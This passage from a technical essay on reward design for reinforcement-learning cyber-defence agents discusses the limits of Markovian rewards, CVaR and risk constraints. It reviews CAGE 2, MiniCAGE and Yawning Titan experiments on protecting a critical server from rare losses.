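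The betting game shows that the designers may need to average something other than the raw return. *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2023) describes one remedy, an algorithm that learns a transformation of the return and then trains the agent on the step-by-step changes in the transformed value. Maximising the average of those changes maximises long-run growth. In the betting game, the right transformation is the logarithm, and the best stake is a quarter of the player's points, which makes the points grow by about 0.6 per cent per round. The method has worked in small tasks such as balancing a pole. Baumann and colleagues say its connection to discounting remains an open question.

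### What a reward function cannot express

Designers who want to average a transformed return need to know whether an ordinary reward can represent it. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare rewards to a language and ask which preferences that language can express. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) had already found, in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, that some tasks can't be captured by any reward of the usual kind.

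Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, applied the question to risk aversion. They studied scalar Markovian rewards, which give a single number that depends only on the current state and action. A designer might have one such reward and want a second whose return is a curved function of the first one's return, so that each further loss counts for more than the last. Skalse and Abate proved that this is impossible when the discount factor is at least 0.5. Under that condition, if two rewards rank all infinite sequences of states and actions in the same order, one return must be an affine transformation of the other, meaning the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. This rules out the logarithm and the exponential used in the entropic measure.

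The proof uses the fact that a discounted return is a weighted sum. Take three kinds of step, worth 0, 4 and 10 points under the first reward:

1. The return of a sequence depends only on the share of the total discounted weight that falls on each kind of step.
2. Some sequence of 10s and 0s puts exactly 40 per cent of the weight on the 10s, so its return equals that of an endless sequence of 4s.
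3. The second reward must keep the same order, so it must also give those two sequences equal returns.
4. Its value for the middle step must therefore lie 40 per cent of the way from its value for the worst step to its value for the best.

The same argument fixes the value of every other step, so the designer can choose only the scale and the starting point. The second stage depends on the discount factor. At 0.4, the first step carries 60 per cent of the total weight, so no sequence can split the weight equally between two kinds of step. Skalse and Abate are unsure whether the theorem fails below 0.5 or only needs a different proof, but designers seldom use such low values.

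Designers can still raise L from 2,000 to 4,000, because that changes the order of some sequences and so the goal. The theorem matters when harm builds up over time. Under the per-step penalty in CAGE 2, a 20-step outage receives twice the penalty of a 10-step one. Suppose a factory can work through a short outage but not a long one, and a 20-step outage does four times the harm of a 10-step one. A reward that depends only on the current state and action can express this only if the state records how long the server has been down.

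Tasks in which each state can follow from only one history are an exception. The state then records the past, so the designer can attach any value to each ending. Skalse and Abate reply that writing such a reward requires detailed knowledge of the environment and that the reward would not carry over to another environment.

### Limits and strict priorities

Skalse and Abate proved a second theorem, which covers agents with several objectives. If a single reward ranks all policies the same way as some combination of the objectives, then so does a weighted sum of their separate rewards. A limit on risk does not behave like a weighted sum. In the worked example, with a limit of 0.0005 losses per episode, a random mixture of the two policies ranks higher as the lean policy's share rises to 4/9, because the mixture earns more. Beyond 4/9 it breaks the limit and ranks lower. The expected return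 of any single reward changes at a constant rate as that share rises, so it cannot rise and then fall as this ranking does.

A single reward generally can't express strict priority for safety either, for a similar reason. Among equally safe policies, the one that earns more must rank higher, so earnings need some positive weight. But with any positive weight, a large enough gain in earnings outweighs a small enough loss of safety. A single reward can express the limit only in trivial cases, where every policy meets it, every policy breaks it, or safety and earnings rank all policies identically. Likewise, it can express strict priority only if the two objectives rank policies identically or in exactly opposite orders, or if only one of them distinguishes between policies.

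Whether this counts against rewards or against limits is disputed. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) show in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that a goal with a limit can violate the independence axiom, as the goal in the worked example does. The guarded policy ranks higher there because it meets the limit and the lean policy breaks it. If a coin is tossed before each episode and the node is switched off on heads, the lean policy's risk falls to 0.0005, which meets the limit, and it earns 5 points on average against 4.5 for the guarded policy. The lean policy now ranks higher, although the coin affects both policies equally.

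An owner with no outside obligations would find that reversal hard to defend, since the coin does not change the episodes in which the node is running. But the factory has to meet a regulator's limit whether or not the limit follows from consistent preferences. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) raises a deeper concern, that a single reward suits only goals whose parts the designer can compare on one scale. A manager who cannot say how many interrupted users are as bad as one destroyed machine may have no such scale.

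Skalse and Abate also consider instructions about what is possible, such as always being able to return to the starting state. For a network defender, this might mean always being able to restore the server from a clean backup. In any one network, an ordinary reward can rank policies as the instruction does, but no single reward can do so in every network unless the instruction does not depend on what is possible. Such instructions could help when a simulator understates a danger, because the agent would avoid states from which an attacker could quickly reach the node, even if the simulated attacker rarely does. They outlined an algorithm for learning these instructions but did not build it.

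### One good policy or a whole ranking

These results all concern ranking every possible policy, but designers usually want only one good policy, which is much easier to express. Skalse and Abate show that a reward of 0 for the desired action in each state and −1 for anything else makes any chosen policy optimal, provided it is deterministic and depends only on the current state. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) gives the same construction with +1 and −1. An ordinary reward can therefore single out the guarded policy if it meets those conditions. It can't single out the mixture that chooses the lean policy four times in nine, because whenever a random mixture is optimal, the actions it mixes are optimal too.

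But a designer who could write down the right action in every state would not need to train an agent. Skalse and Abate add that training in a complex task rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies that training produces. The 0-and-−1 reward ranks them badly, because a defender loses 10 points for restoring ten user machines unnecessarily but only 1 for ignoring a single alert on the operational server.

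How much the theorems matter depends on how close training gets to the optimum. They do not show that an ordinary reward will fail to protect a critical node. For one all-or-nothing loss, a reward with an explicit loss L already ranks policies by earnings and risk as an owner who accepts the expected-utility axioms would want.

### Adding a running total

Defenders of expected reward have a stronger reply when harm builds up over time: the agent can be given more information about the past. Bowling and colleagues show that the four expected-utility axioms guarantee a suitable reward if it may depend on the whole history. A reward based only on the latest step requires a fifth axiom. Roughly, adding the same first step to two possible futures must multiply the difference in their utility by a factor that depends only on that step.

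An agent that dislikes variation breaks this axiom. Suppose it receives 0 or 1 point by chance and can then choose whether to take 1 more. Always taking the extra point gives a total of 1 or 2, while taking it only after a 0 always gives 1. An agent that dislikes variation enough will prefer the second option. Its best choice then depends on what it received earlier, so the current state has to include that amount.

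Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, extend to other goals the running total of rewards that static CVaR requires. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) traces the idea to Bäuerle and Ott, who used it in 2011 to optimise CVaR. Without discounting, the designer can turn any function f of the final total into a reward for each step:

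reward = f(new total) − f(old total)

When the rewards are added up, every value of f cancels except the first and the last. In the outage example, let the total be the number of steps the server has been down, and let the harm be the square of that number. The agent loses 1 point for the first step of an outage, 3 for the second, 5 for the third and 19 for the tenth. It loses 100 points over 10 steps and 400 over 20, as the designer wanted. The goal is still an expected return, and an ordinary algorithm can maximize it.

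Some goals remain out of reach:

| Goal | Reward based on state and action | With the running total added |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed penalty for one loss | Yes | Yes |
| Harm that grows faster than an outage's length | No | Yes |
| Best CVaR for the whole episode | Not in general | Yes, after a search for the right starting total |
| A limit on the probability of loss | No | No |
| No chance of loss whatever | No | No |

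A reward still cannot express the limit, because the limit concerns all the episodes a policy could produce, while the running total records only the current one. Ávila Pires and colleagues proved that no reward can reproduce an objective that is not an expected utility, even if the reward can depend on the running total. Their example is a rule that treats any chance of a negative return as equally unacceptable. Like an infinite penalty, such a rule would not help anyone choose between the lean and guarded policies for a critical node.

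With discounting, the reply applies to even fewer cases, because the function f must keep its shape when the designer rescales the total, as a square does but an exponential does not. Bäuerle and Ott's version also has a practical drawback. *Decoupling Time and Risk* notes that it gives the agent only sparse rewards, a problem researchers were still working on in 2026. Ávila Pires and colleagues tested their agent on small grids and the video game *Pong*, where one trained agent could aim for different final scores. Neither test resembles a network in which the defender can see only part of what the attacker has done.

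### Telling a wrong goal from a wrong set-up

Designers need to look at individual episodes first, because an average can hide rare catastrophic losses. *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that a winning CAGE entry lost an average of 8.09 points over 100 steps against B-line. Since each step with a compromised operational server costs 10 points, the paper concludes that on average the attacker never compromised it. But 1,000 episodes at that average lose 8,090 points in total, which could include ten episodes where the server was compromised for 50 steps, at 500 points each. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the average alone cannot rule it out.

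The next step is to compare the trained agent with a safer policy, perhaps one written by hand, under the exact reward used in training. If the safer policy scores higher, training failed to find a policy that was better under its own reward. More data on losses or a better algorithm would then help more than a new objective.

If the riskier policy scores higher, designers can change the set-up one step at a time: remove the discount, join the episodes together, equalise their lengths and vary the attack rates. If a change makes the safer policy score higher and matches how the real factory works, the original set-up had a fault. For example, the lean policy's advantage in unpenalised episodes disappears once a lost node stays lost.

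If the owner still objects to the winning policy after these corrections, the designers can ask whether another hour of outage does more harm when the server has already been down for a day. If it does, and the state contains no record of the outage, the reward cannot express what the owner wants. Adding that record fixes this and keeps expected return as the goal. If the owner thinks the loss itself is worse than L implies, L is too low.

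The coin toss gives the clearest evidence that expected reward is the wrong goal. The designers can ask the owner to choose between two policies, then ask again after adding to both the same chance that the node will be switched off. If the owner changes their answer and stands by the change after the designers explain the reversal, no expected reward can represent their goal. This is likely when a law or contract fixes the permitted rate of loss, and the agent then needs an explicit limit. If the owner withdraws the new answer, they were probably using the limit as a substitute for putting a value on the loss, and the designers can go back to estimating L.

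## What experiments in network defence show

The arguments so far mostly depend on an agent learning the policy its reward favours. Bates and colleagues tested how far this holds in network defence by training many defenders on different rewards and comparing the results. In their 2023 study they varied the sizes of the CAGE 2 penalties, and in their 2026 study they varied which events earned or lost the defender points.

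### Changing the size of the penalties

In 2023, Bates and colleagues used the program that had won the CAGE 2 competition, which learns by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy. They trained it on the original penalties and on three rescaled versions, with 15 runs of 75,000 episodes for each version and attacker. They scored every agent on the original penalties over 1,000 episodes. The table shows average scores for 100-step episodes.

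| Version | Penalties in training | Score against B-line | Score against Meander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.1, 1, 10 | −16.0 | −17.0 |
| All divided by ten | 0.01, 0.1, 1 | −15.9 | −43.7 |
| All multiplied by ten | 1, 10, 100 | −16.1 | −17.2 |
| Only the two larger penalties multiplied by ten | 0.1, 10, 100 | −15.7 | −42.2 |

Against B-line, the final scores hardly differed, though both sets of larger penalties sped up early learning. Against Meander, two of the versions did far worse than the original.

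Bates and colleagues describe the version in the last row as raising the penalties that concern the operational server. But in their list of values, every 1-point penalty rises to 10, which would include the penalty for a restoration. Restoring a user machine then subtracts 10 points, while leaving the attacker on it subtracts 0.1 per step. A restoration must therefore prevent 100 steps of that smaller penalty, instead of ten, to make up for the points it subtracts. In a 100-step episode, the agent scores higher by leaving the attacker on the machine, provided the attacker gets no further.

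The scores fit this explanation. Comparing the 50-step and 100-step results suggests that these agents lost about 0.52 points per step against Meander in the second half of an episode, compared with 0.16 for agents trained on the original penalties. An attacker with root on all four user machines besides its entry point would account for 0.4 of the 0.52 points. B-line takes few user machines on its way to the server, so an agent that neglects them loses little against it. Raising a penalty to protect the servers may therefore have led the agent to give up the user machines, because it also changed the relative penalties for restorations and break-ins.

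The relative sizes of the penalties can't fully explain the results. Dividing every penalty by ten preserves their relative sizes and leaves the best policy unchanged, yet agents trained this way scored −43.7, so training must have failed to find that policy. Bates and colleagues suggest that very small penalties gave the agents too weak a signal to learn from efficiently.

In 2026, they added the same constant to every reward, which also should not change the best policy but did change how well the agents learned. Their PPO program applied one shared limit to the updates for choosing actions and for predicting future reward. When prediction errors were large, the prediction updates took up most of the limit, leaving little for improving the choice of actions. After they separated the limits and retuned the program, agents learned about equally well with most of the constants. Rescaling does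 not always impair learning. In *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (2025), Tholl, Rivest and colleagues compressed the CAGE 2 reward to a range of about −2.5 to 2.5, and their agents still learned.

The 2023 results include only total scores, with no separate count of disruptions to the operational server. A separate count would help explain the spread of the scores. Against Meander, multiplying every penalty by ten moved the average only from −17.0 to −17.2, but the standard deviation rose from 4.3 to 8.2. One outage of nearly 20 steps in about every 840 episodes, taking roughly 200 points off the score each time, would produce both changes. That frequency is close to the lean policy's loss rate. The change in the average could be due to chance, and there is no evidence that such outages happened, but the published figures cannot rule them out.

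Small differences between these scores deserve little weight. When the organisers fixed two bugs in August 2022, the winning program's score against the B-line attacker fell from −13.8 to −16.0 after retraining, a larger change than any rescaling produced against the same attacker. Emerson and colleagues later reported further faults, including the unreliable penalties described earlier.

### Five rewards and one yardstick

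In 2026, Bates and colleagues compared five kinds of reward in Yawning Titan and four of them in MiniCAGE, the faster version of CAGE 2.

| Reward | In Yawning Titan | In MiniCAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | +1 on each step when the network is clean | +1 on each step when the network is clean and the attacker is still in the user subnet |
| Sparse negative | −1 on each step when the attacker holds every node | −1 when the attacker disrupts the operational server |
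| Mixed | Both of the above | Both of the above |
| Dense negative | −1 per compromised node | Not used |
| Complex dense | −1 per compromised node, plus penalties for actions | The default CAGE 2 penalties |

Each group of agents had a different reward, so Bates and colleagues could not use reward to compare them. Instead, they counted the compromised machines on each step, including any that the defender recovered before the step ended, and called this the ground truth score. They trained 25 agents for each setting and tested each agent for 1,000 episodes of 100 steps.

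In Yawning Titan, the nodes formed a line and the attacker entered at a fixed point. It attacked on 90 per cent of steps and its attacks never failed. The networks had between 2 and 50 nodes, and the attacker moved first, second or in a random order. When the defender could scan, restore nodes and place decoys, the average numbers of compromised nodes were:

| Reward | Average | Average in the worst 5% of episodes |
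|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Sparse positive | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Complex dense | 6.2 | 6.5 |
| Dense negative | 6.3 | 6.6 |
| Sparse negative | 10.3 | 10.9 |

With 50 nodes and the attacker moving first, all 25 sparse positive agents and all 25 mixed agents found the best possible policy. None of the agents with the other three rewards did. The task was much harder when the order of moves was random, and even the mixed agents averaged 18 compromised nodes out of 50.

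These results strongly support rewarding a clean network when the aim is to keep the number of compromised nodes low. They are weaker evidence about asset protection, because the Yawning Titan tests had no critical node and the count excludes the harm done by restoring machines. When the attacker moved first, the sparse positive and mixed agents restored a node on all 100 steps. This gave a perfect result in the simulator, but reinstalling machines that often would leave a factory little time to work.

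### What happened to the critical server

MiniCAGE has a critical node, the operational server, and the ranking in that environment depends on the measure used. All the agents in this table were trained with PPO and faced B-line.

| Reward | Compromised machines per step | Compromised machines per step, worst 5% | Server disruptions per episode | Times per episode the attacker gained root on the server |
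|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | 1.29 | 3.11 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Mixed | 1.35 | 2.93 | 2.56 | 3.94 |
| Default penalties | 1.41 | 2.02 | 0.03 | 8.12 |
| Sparse negative | 2.77 | 3.64 | 4.93 | 11.55 |

The sparse positive agents had the fewest compromised machines on average, though their 95 per cent confidence interval slightly overlaps that of the default agents. The default agents did better in the worst 5 per cent of episodes and had about a ninth as many disruptions. With a second training algorithm, a deep Q-network, the default penalties also gave the best result in the worst 5 per cent of episodes, with 2.32 compromised machines against 2.97 for the sparse positive reward.

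The two kinds of agent defended the network in different places. The sparse positive agents made 63 of their 66 restorations per episode on user machines and usually kept the attacker there. The default agents made 57 of their 86 restorations on enterprise machines and 12 on the operational server. They let the attacker reach the server about eight times per episode but removed it so quickly that it caused only one disruption for every 270 times it gained root. The sparse positive agents rarely let the attacker reach the server, but there were nearly as many disruptions as break-ins there.

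Bates and colleagues prefer the sparse positive agents' approach because user machines have the fewest privileges and matter least to operations. They suggest that sacrificing enterprise machines might be the best way to protect the server above all else, but consider it untenable in practice. Their concern is reasonable, because if just one in 32 of the attacker's break-ins at the server led to one more disruption, perhaps because a restoration took too long, the default agents would have as many disruptions as the sparse positive agents have now. Slower restorations would probably hurt the sparse positive agents too, so the default agents' true margin could be wider. In the current simulator, however, an owner who cared only about the server would choose the default agents.

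### Why penalising only the disaster failed

The sparse negative reward comes closest to the instruction "do not lose this node". Although an agent that maximised it perfectly would have the fewest disruptions, the agents trained on it had the most, more than 160 times as many as the default agents.

Scored on the sparse negative reward without discounting, the default agents would average −0.03 per episode and the sparse negative agents −4.93. A much better policy therefore existed under the reward the sparse negative agents were trained on, but they did not learn it. Changing the objective to CVaR would not address that failure unless it also helped the agent learn.

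Bates and colleagues attribute the problem to the attacker reaching the disaster less often as the defender improves, which leaves the agent with fewer of the penalties that could teach it to improve further. By contrast, a better defender earns a reward for a clean network more often.

In Yawning Titan, the sparse negative reward penalised only total defeat. With decoys available and the attacker moving first, agents trained with this reward averaged a reward of 0.0 to one decimal place while the attacker held about nine nodes, so they had almost no penalties left to learn from.

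The vanishing signal is a weaker explanation in MiniCAGE, where the agents still received about five penalties per episode. A likelier cause is that the penalty comes at the end of a long attack, and the agent cannot tell from a single number which earlier action would have stopped it. The pattern of restorations fits that explanation, since the agents concentrated on the place where the penalty occurred. They restored the operational server 17 times per episode and the user machines fewer than seven times.

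Making rewards negative does not in itself harm training. Bates and colleagues subtracted 1 from every sparse positive reward in a ten-node Yawning Titan network, which left only penalties, given whenever the attacker held any node. Agents trained with this reward did about as well as before. Performance seems to depend on whether an agent can often compare a step that went well with one that went badly.

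The mixed reward result also suggests that training was at fault. This reward adds a penalty for disruption to the sparse positive reward, yet disruptions rose from 0.28 to 2.56 per episode. Perfect training could not produce this increase, because an agent would accept more disruptions only to gain more clean steps, and the best sparse positive agent already has as many clean steps as possible.

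A rare loss makes the shortage of signal much worse. The MiniCAGE agents trained for 2.5 million steps, or 25,000 episodes of 100 steps. Over that many episodes, the lean policy would lose its node about 25 times and the guarded policy two or three times. *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (2026) describes CAGE 2 agents that trained for only 500,000 steps, or 2,500 episodes of 200 steps. A guarded policy would have a 78 per cent chance of finishing that training without a loss. This supports position two, that a correct penalty can fail for lack of data.

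### Choosing what to measure

A count of compromised machines gives the operational server the same weight as a receptionist's computer. The results allow a rough calculation of when that changes the ranking. Over 100 steps, the default agents had 141 machine-steps of compromise and the sparse positive agents had 129, a difference of 12. The sparse positive agents had 0.25 more disruptions. The default agents are therefore better whenever one disruption does more harm than

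12 / 0.25 = 48 steps with the attacker on one machine

The CAGE 2 penalties count one disruption as equal to 100 steps of attacker access to a user machine. This is above the break-even penalty of 48, so the default agents win under the CAGE 2 penalties. As with the break-even penalty for the lean and guarded policies, an owner can compare the figure of 48 with the real harm from a disruption, which is hard to do with two separate rankings.

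Bates and colleagues also scored all the MiniCAGE agents on the default penalties:

| Reward in training | Mean score per step | Median score per step |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | −1.37 | −0.97 |
| Mixed | −1.01 | −0.96 |
| Default penalties | −0.99 | −1.09 |
| Sparse negative | −2.25 | −2.04 |

The sparse positive agents have a better median but a worse mean than the default agents. The same is true of the lean policy compared with the guarded policy when L is 2,000.

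Bates and colleagues attribute the sparse positive agents' tail of very low scores to a higher chance of disruption and its large penalty. If the scores and the action counts describe the same agents, disruptions explain little of the difference in mean scores, because 0.25 extra disruptions account for only 2.5 of the 38 points over 100 steps. The sparse positive agents also lost about 19 fewer points for restorations, so the gap to explain is even larger. Most of it could come from the attacker staying on enterprise servers for long periods, at a penalty of 1 point per step.

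The totals are also a poor measure of how well an agent protects the network. The default agents lost about 99 points per episode, about 86 of them for their own restorations. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, found the same problem in the fourth CAGE challenge. They studied KEEP and H-MARL Expert, the two published defenders whose trained versions are available. Restoration penalties made up 41 per cent of KEEP's losses and about 40 of the 51 points that separated the two defenders. The simulator also deducts a point for a restoration it discards because the agent is still busy with another action. The challenge's published reward tables do not list the restoration penalty.

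Counting disruptions avoids this confusion, but an average count doesn't show how they cluster. An average of 0.28 per episode could mean one brief disruption in 28 per cent of episodes or a 28-step outage in 1 per cent. *No One Architecture Fits All* (2026), a study of attacking agents, reports both the percentage of episodes in which the attacker achieves disruption and the average number of successful impacts. Defenders' results would be more useful in the same form. The study ran 200 episodes per configuration, which suits common disruptions, but 200 episodes of the lean policy would have an 82 per cent chance of showing no losses.

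### Scripted attackers and frequent losses

The 2026 MiniCAGE tests used only one attacker, B-line. Relying on one attacker is risky because, in the 2023 results, two sets of penalties that worked against B-line did badly against another attacker, Meander. Neither study tested an unscripted attacker.

A modest change to the attacker's script can greatly increase a defender's losses. Rice and colleagues made the CAGE 4 attacker gain root faster, return to machines it already held and spend more time disrupting services. KEEP's average score fell from −187 to −1,116 and H-MARL Expert's from −136 to −843, so both lost about six times as much as before. If the attacker's choice of actions can change the result that much, a loss rate measured against one script is weak evidence of the rate in a real network. Tholl and colleagues note that agents trained in these simulators are not used in operational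 settings, partly because real attackers don't keep to predefined rules.

Disruptions were also fairly common. The default agents suffered one in 3 per cent of episodes, assuming no episode had more than one, which is 30 times the lean policy's loss rate. The defender could also restore the server afterwards. The experiments therefore show how rewards affect a fairly common, reversible loss, and data would be even scarcer for a catastrophic one.

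### Tests of CVaR and risk limits

Bates and colleagues used CVaR only to measure the worst 5 per cent of results after training. They call training on it a promising direction for future work in cyber defence.

The closest test so far is in *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response*, where Silva (2026) trained defenders for the fourth CAGE challenge. Silva limited the harm the defenders themselves could do. An episode passed if they made no more than 50 restorations, 20 firewall changes and 10 restorations without visible evidence of an attack. One system used adjustable multipliers and a fallback for when the allowance ran out. A larger system also used CVaR to give extra weight to bad episodes, estimated the attacker's state and screened actions for their likely effects. Silva trained each system three times and tested each run on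 200 episodes.

| System | Average restorations per episode | Episodes over the limit of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| No limits | 355 | 100% |
| Limits and fallback | 15.5 | 0.3% |
| Larger system with CVaR | 48.2 | 13.8% |

The limits clearly worked for restorations, which occur often enough to give plenty of feedback. The larger system did worse on this measure, but that is weak evidence against CVaR because several other parts changed at the same time. Silva's formal objective limits the average number of restorations, while the test applies the limit to each episode. An agent can therefore average below 50, as the larger system did with 48, and still exceed 50 in many episodes. These headline results concern disruption by the defenders, so they do not show whether limits or CVaR would protect a critical server from an attacker.

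A power grid blackout is closer to an irreversible loss. *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) explains that a blackout is the "game over" state in the reinforcement learning challenge for grid control. Operators also have to keep the grid safe if any single component fails, so they have to give up some efficiency in advance, as the guarded policy does.

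*Preventive Energy Management for Distribution Systems Under Uncertain Events* (2024) applies CVaR to managing local power networks to address rare, high-impact events. It defines CVaR as the average of all losses at or above VaR. This definition suits losses that vary smoothly, such as undelivered power, but, as with the lean policy, it does not suit a rare all-or-nothing loss.

Another grid study, *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026), uses a neural network to estimate the risk of overload after each possible action, then steers the agent towards safer actions. It reports a good balance between control and computing time on three realistic grids, though specialised methods still did better on larger ones. Overloads are a warning sign of blackouts and happen more often, which makes them easier to learn from. The method relies on the physics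 of the grid to predict overloads, and a network defender has no comparable laws for predicting an attacker's next move.

### An experiment that could separate the four positions

None of these studies compares the four approaches on the same task. MiniCAGE would suit such a comparison, since it runs hundreds of times faster than the original simulator when many episodes run in parallel. Researchers would need to change the loss so that the operational server stays down after the first disruption and the agent receives one large penalty. They could then weaken the attacker until a competent defender loses the server about once in 1,000 episodes. The reward should also include useful work, so that the agent receives less reward if it protects the server by shutting it down.

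The agents could pursue one of three objectives:

- the highest expected return with L = 2,000
- the best CVaR at 1 per cent with the same L
- the most useful work with no more than 0.0005 losses per episode

For each objective, half the agents would train on losses at their natural rate and half on losses made more common, with weights to correct for the higher rate. Another group should maximise expected return with L = 200,000, because CVaR at 1 per cent has roughly the same effect when the loss is all-or-nothing. If that group matched the CVaR agents, the benefit of CVaR would come from the larger penalty.

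Every group should get the same number of simulated steps, including those used to tune α, adjust multipliers or build the sampler. Each group would also need many training runs, because a ranking based on one agent per group could easily reflect luck. When Rice and colleagues retrained KEEP three times with a corrected version of its training program, the final scores ranged from −317 to −190.

The main result should be the percentage of episodes in which the agent loses the server, with useful work and restorations reported separately. By the two-standard-error rule, distinguishing a loss rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 2,000 takes about 24,000 test episodes per policy, and Bates and colleagues used 1,000. The researchers should repeat the test with an attacker the agents did not encounter in training.

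If ordinary training with L = 2,000 gave an expected return as high as any other group's, a correct penalty would be enough for this task. If agents did well only with the extra losses, whatever their objective, the main problem would be the shortage of data. This second outcome seems the most likely because the sparse negative reward failed, although the loss in that experiment was thousands of times more common.

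Testing the case for CVaR would require a version of the task in which outages vary in length. To justify its use, CVaR would have to prevent more of the long outages than an ordinary penalty does, for the same amount of useful work. To test the case for limits, the researchers could double the value of useful work and retrain the agents without changing any other settings. An agent with a fixed penalty might then lose the server more often, while one with a working limit should still lose it no more than once in 2,000 episodes.
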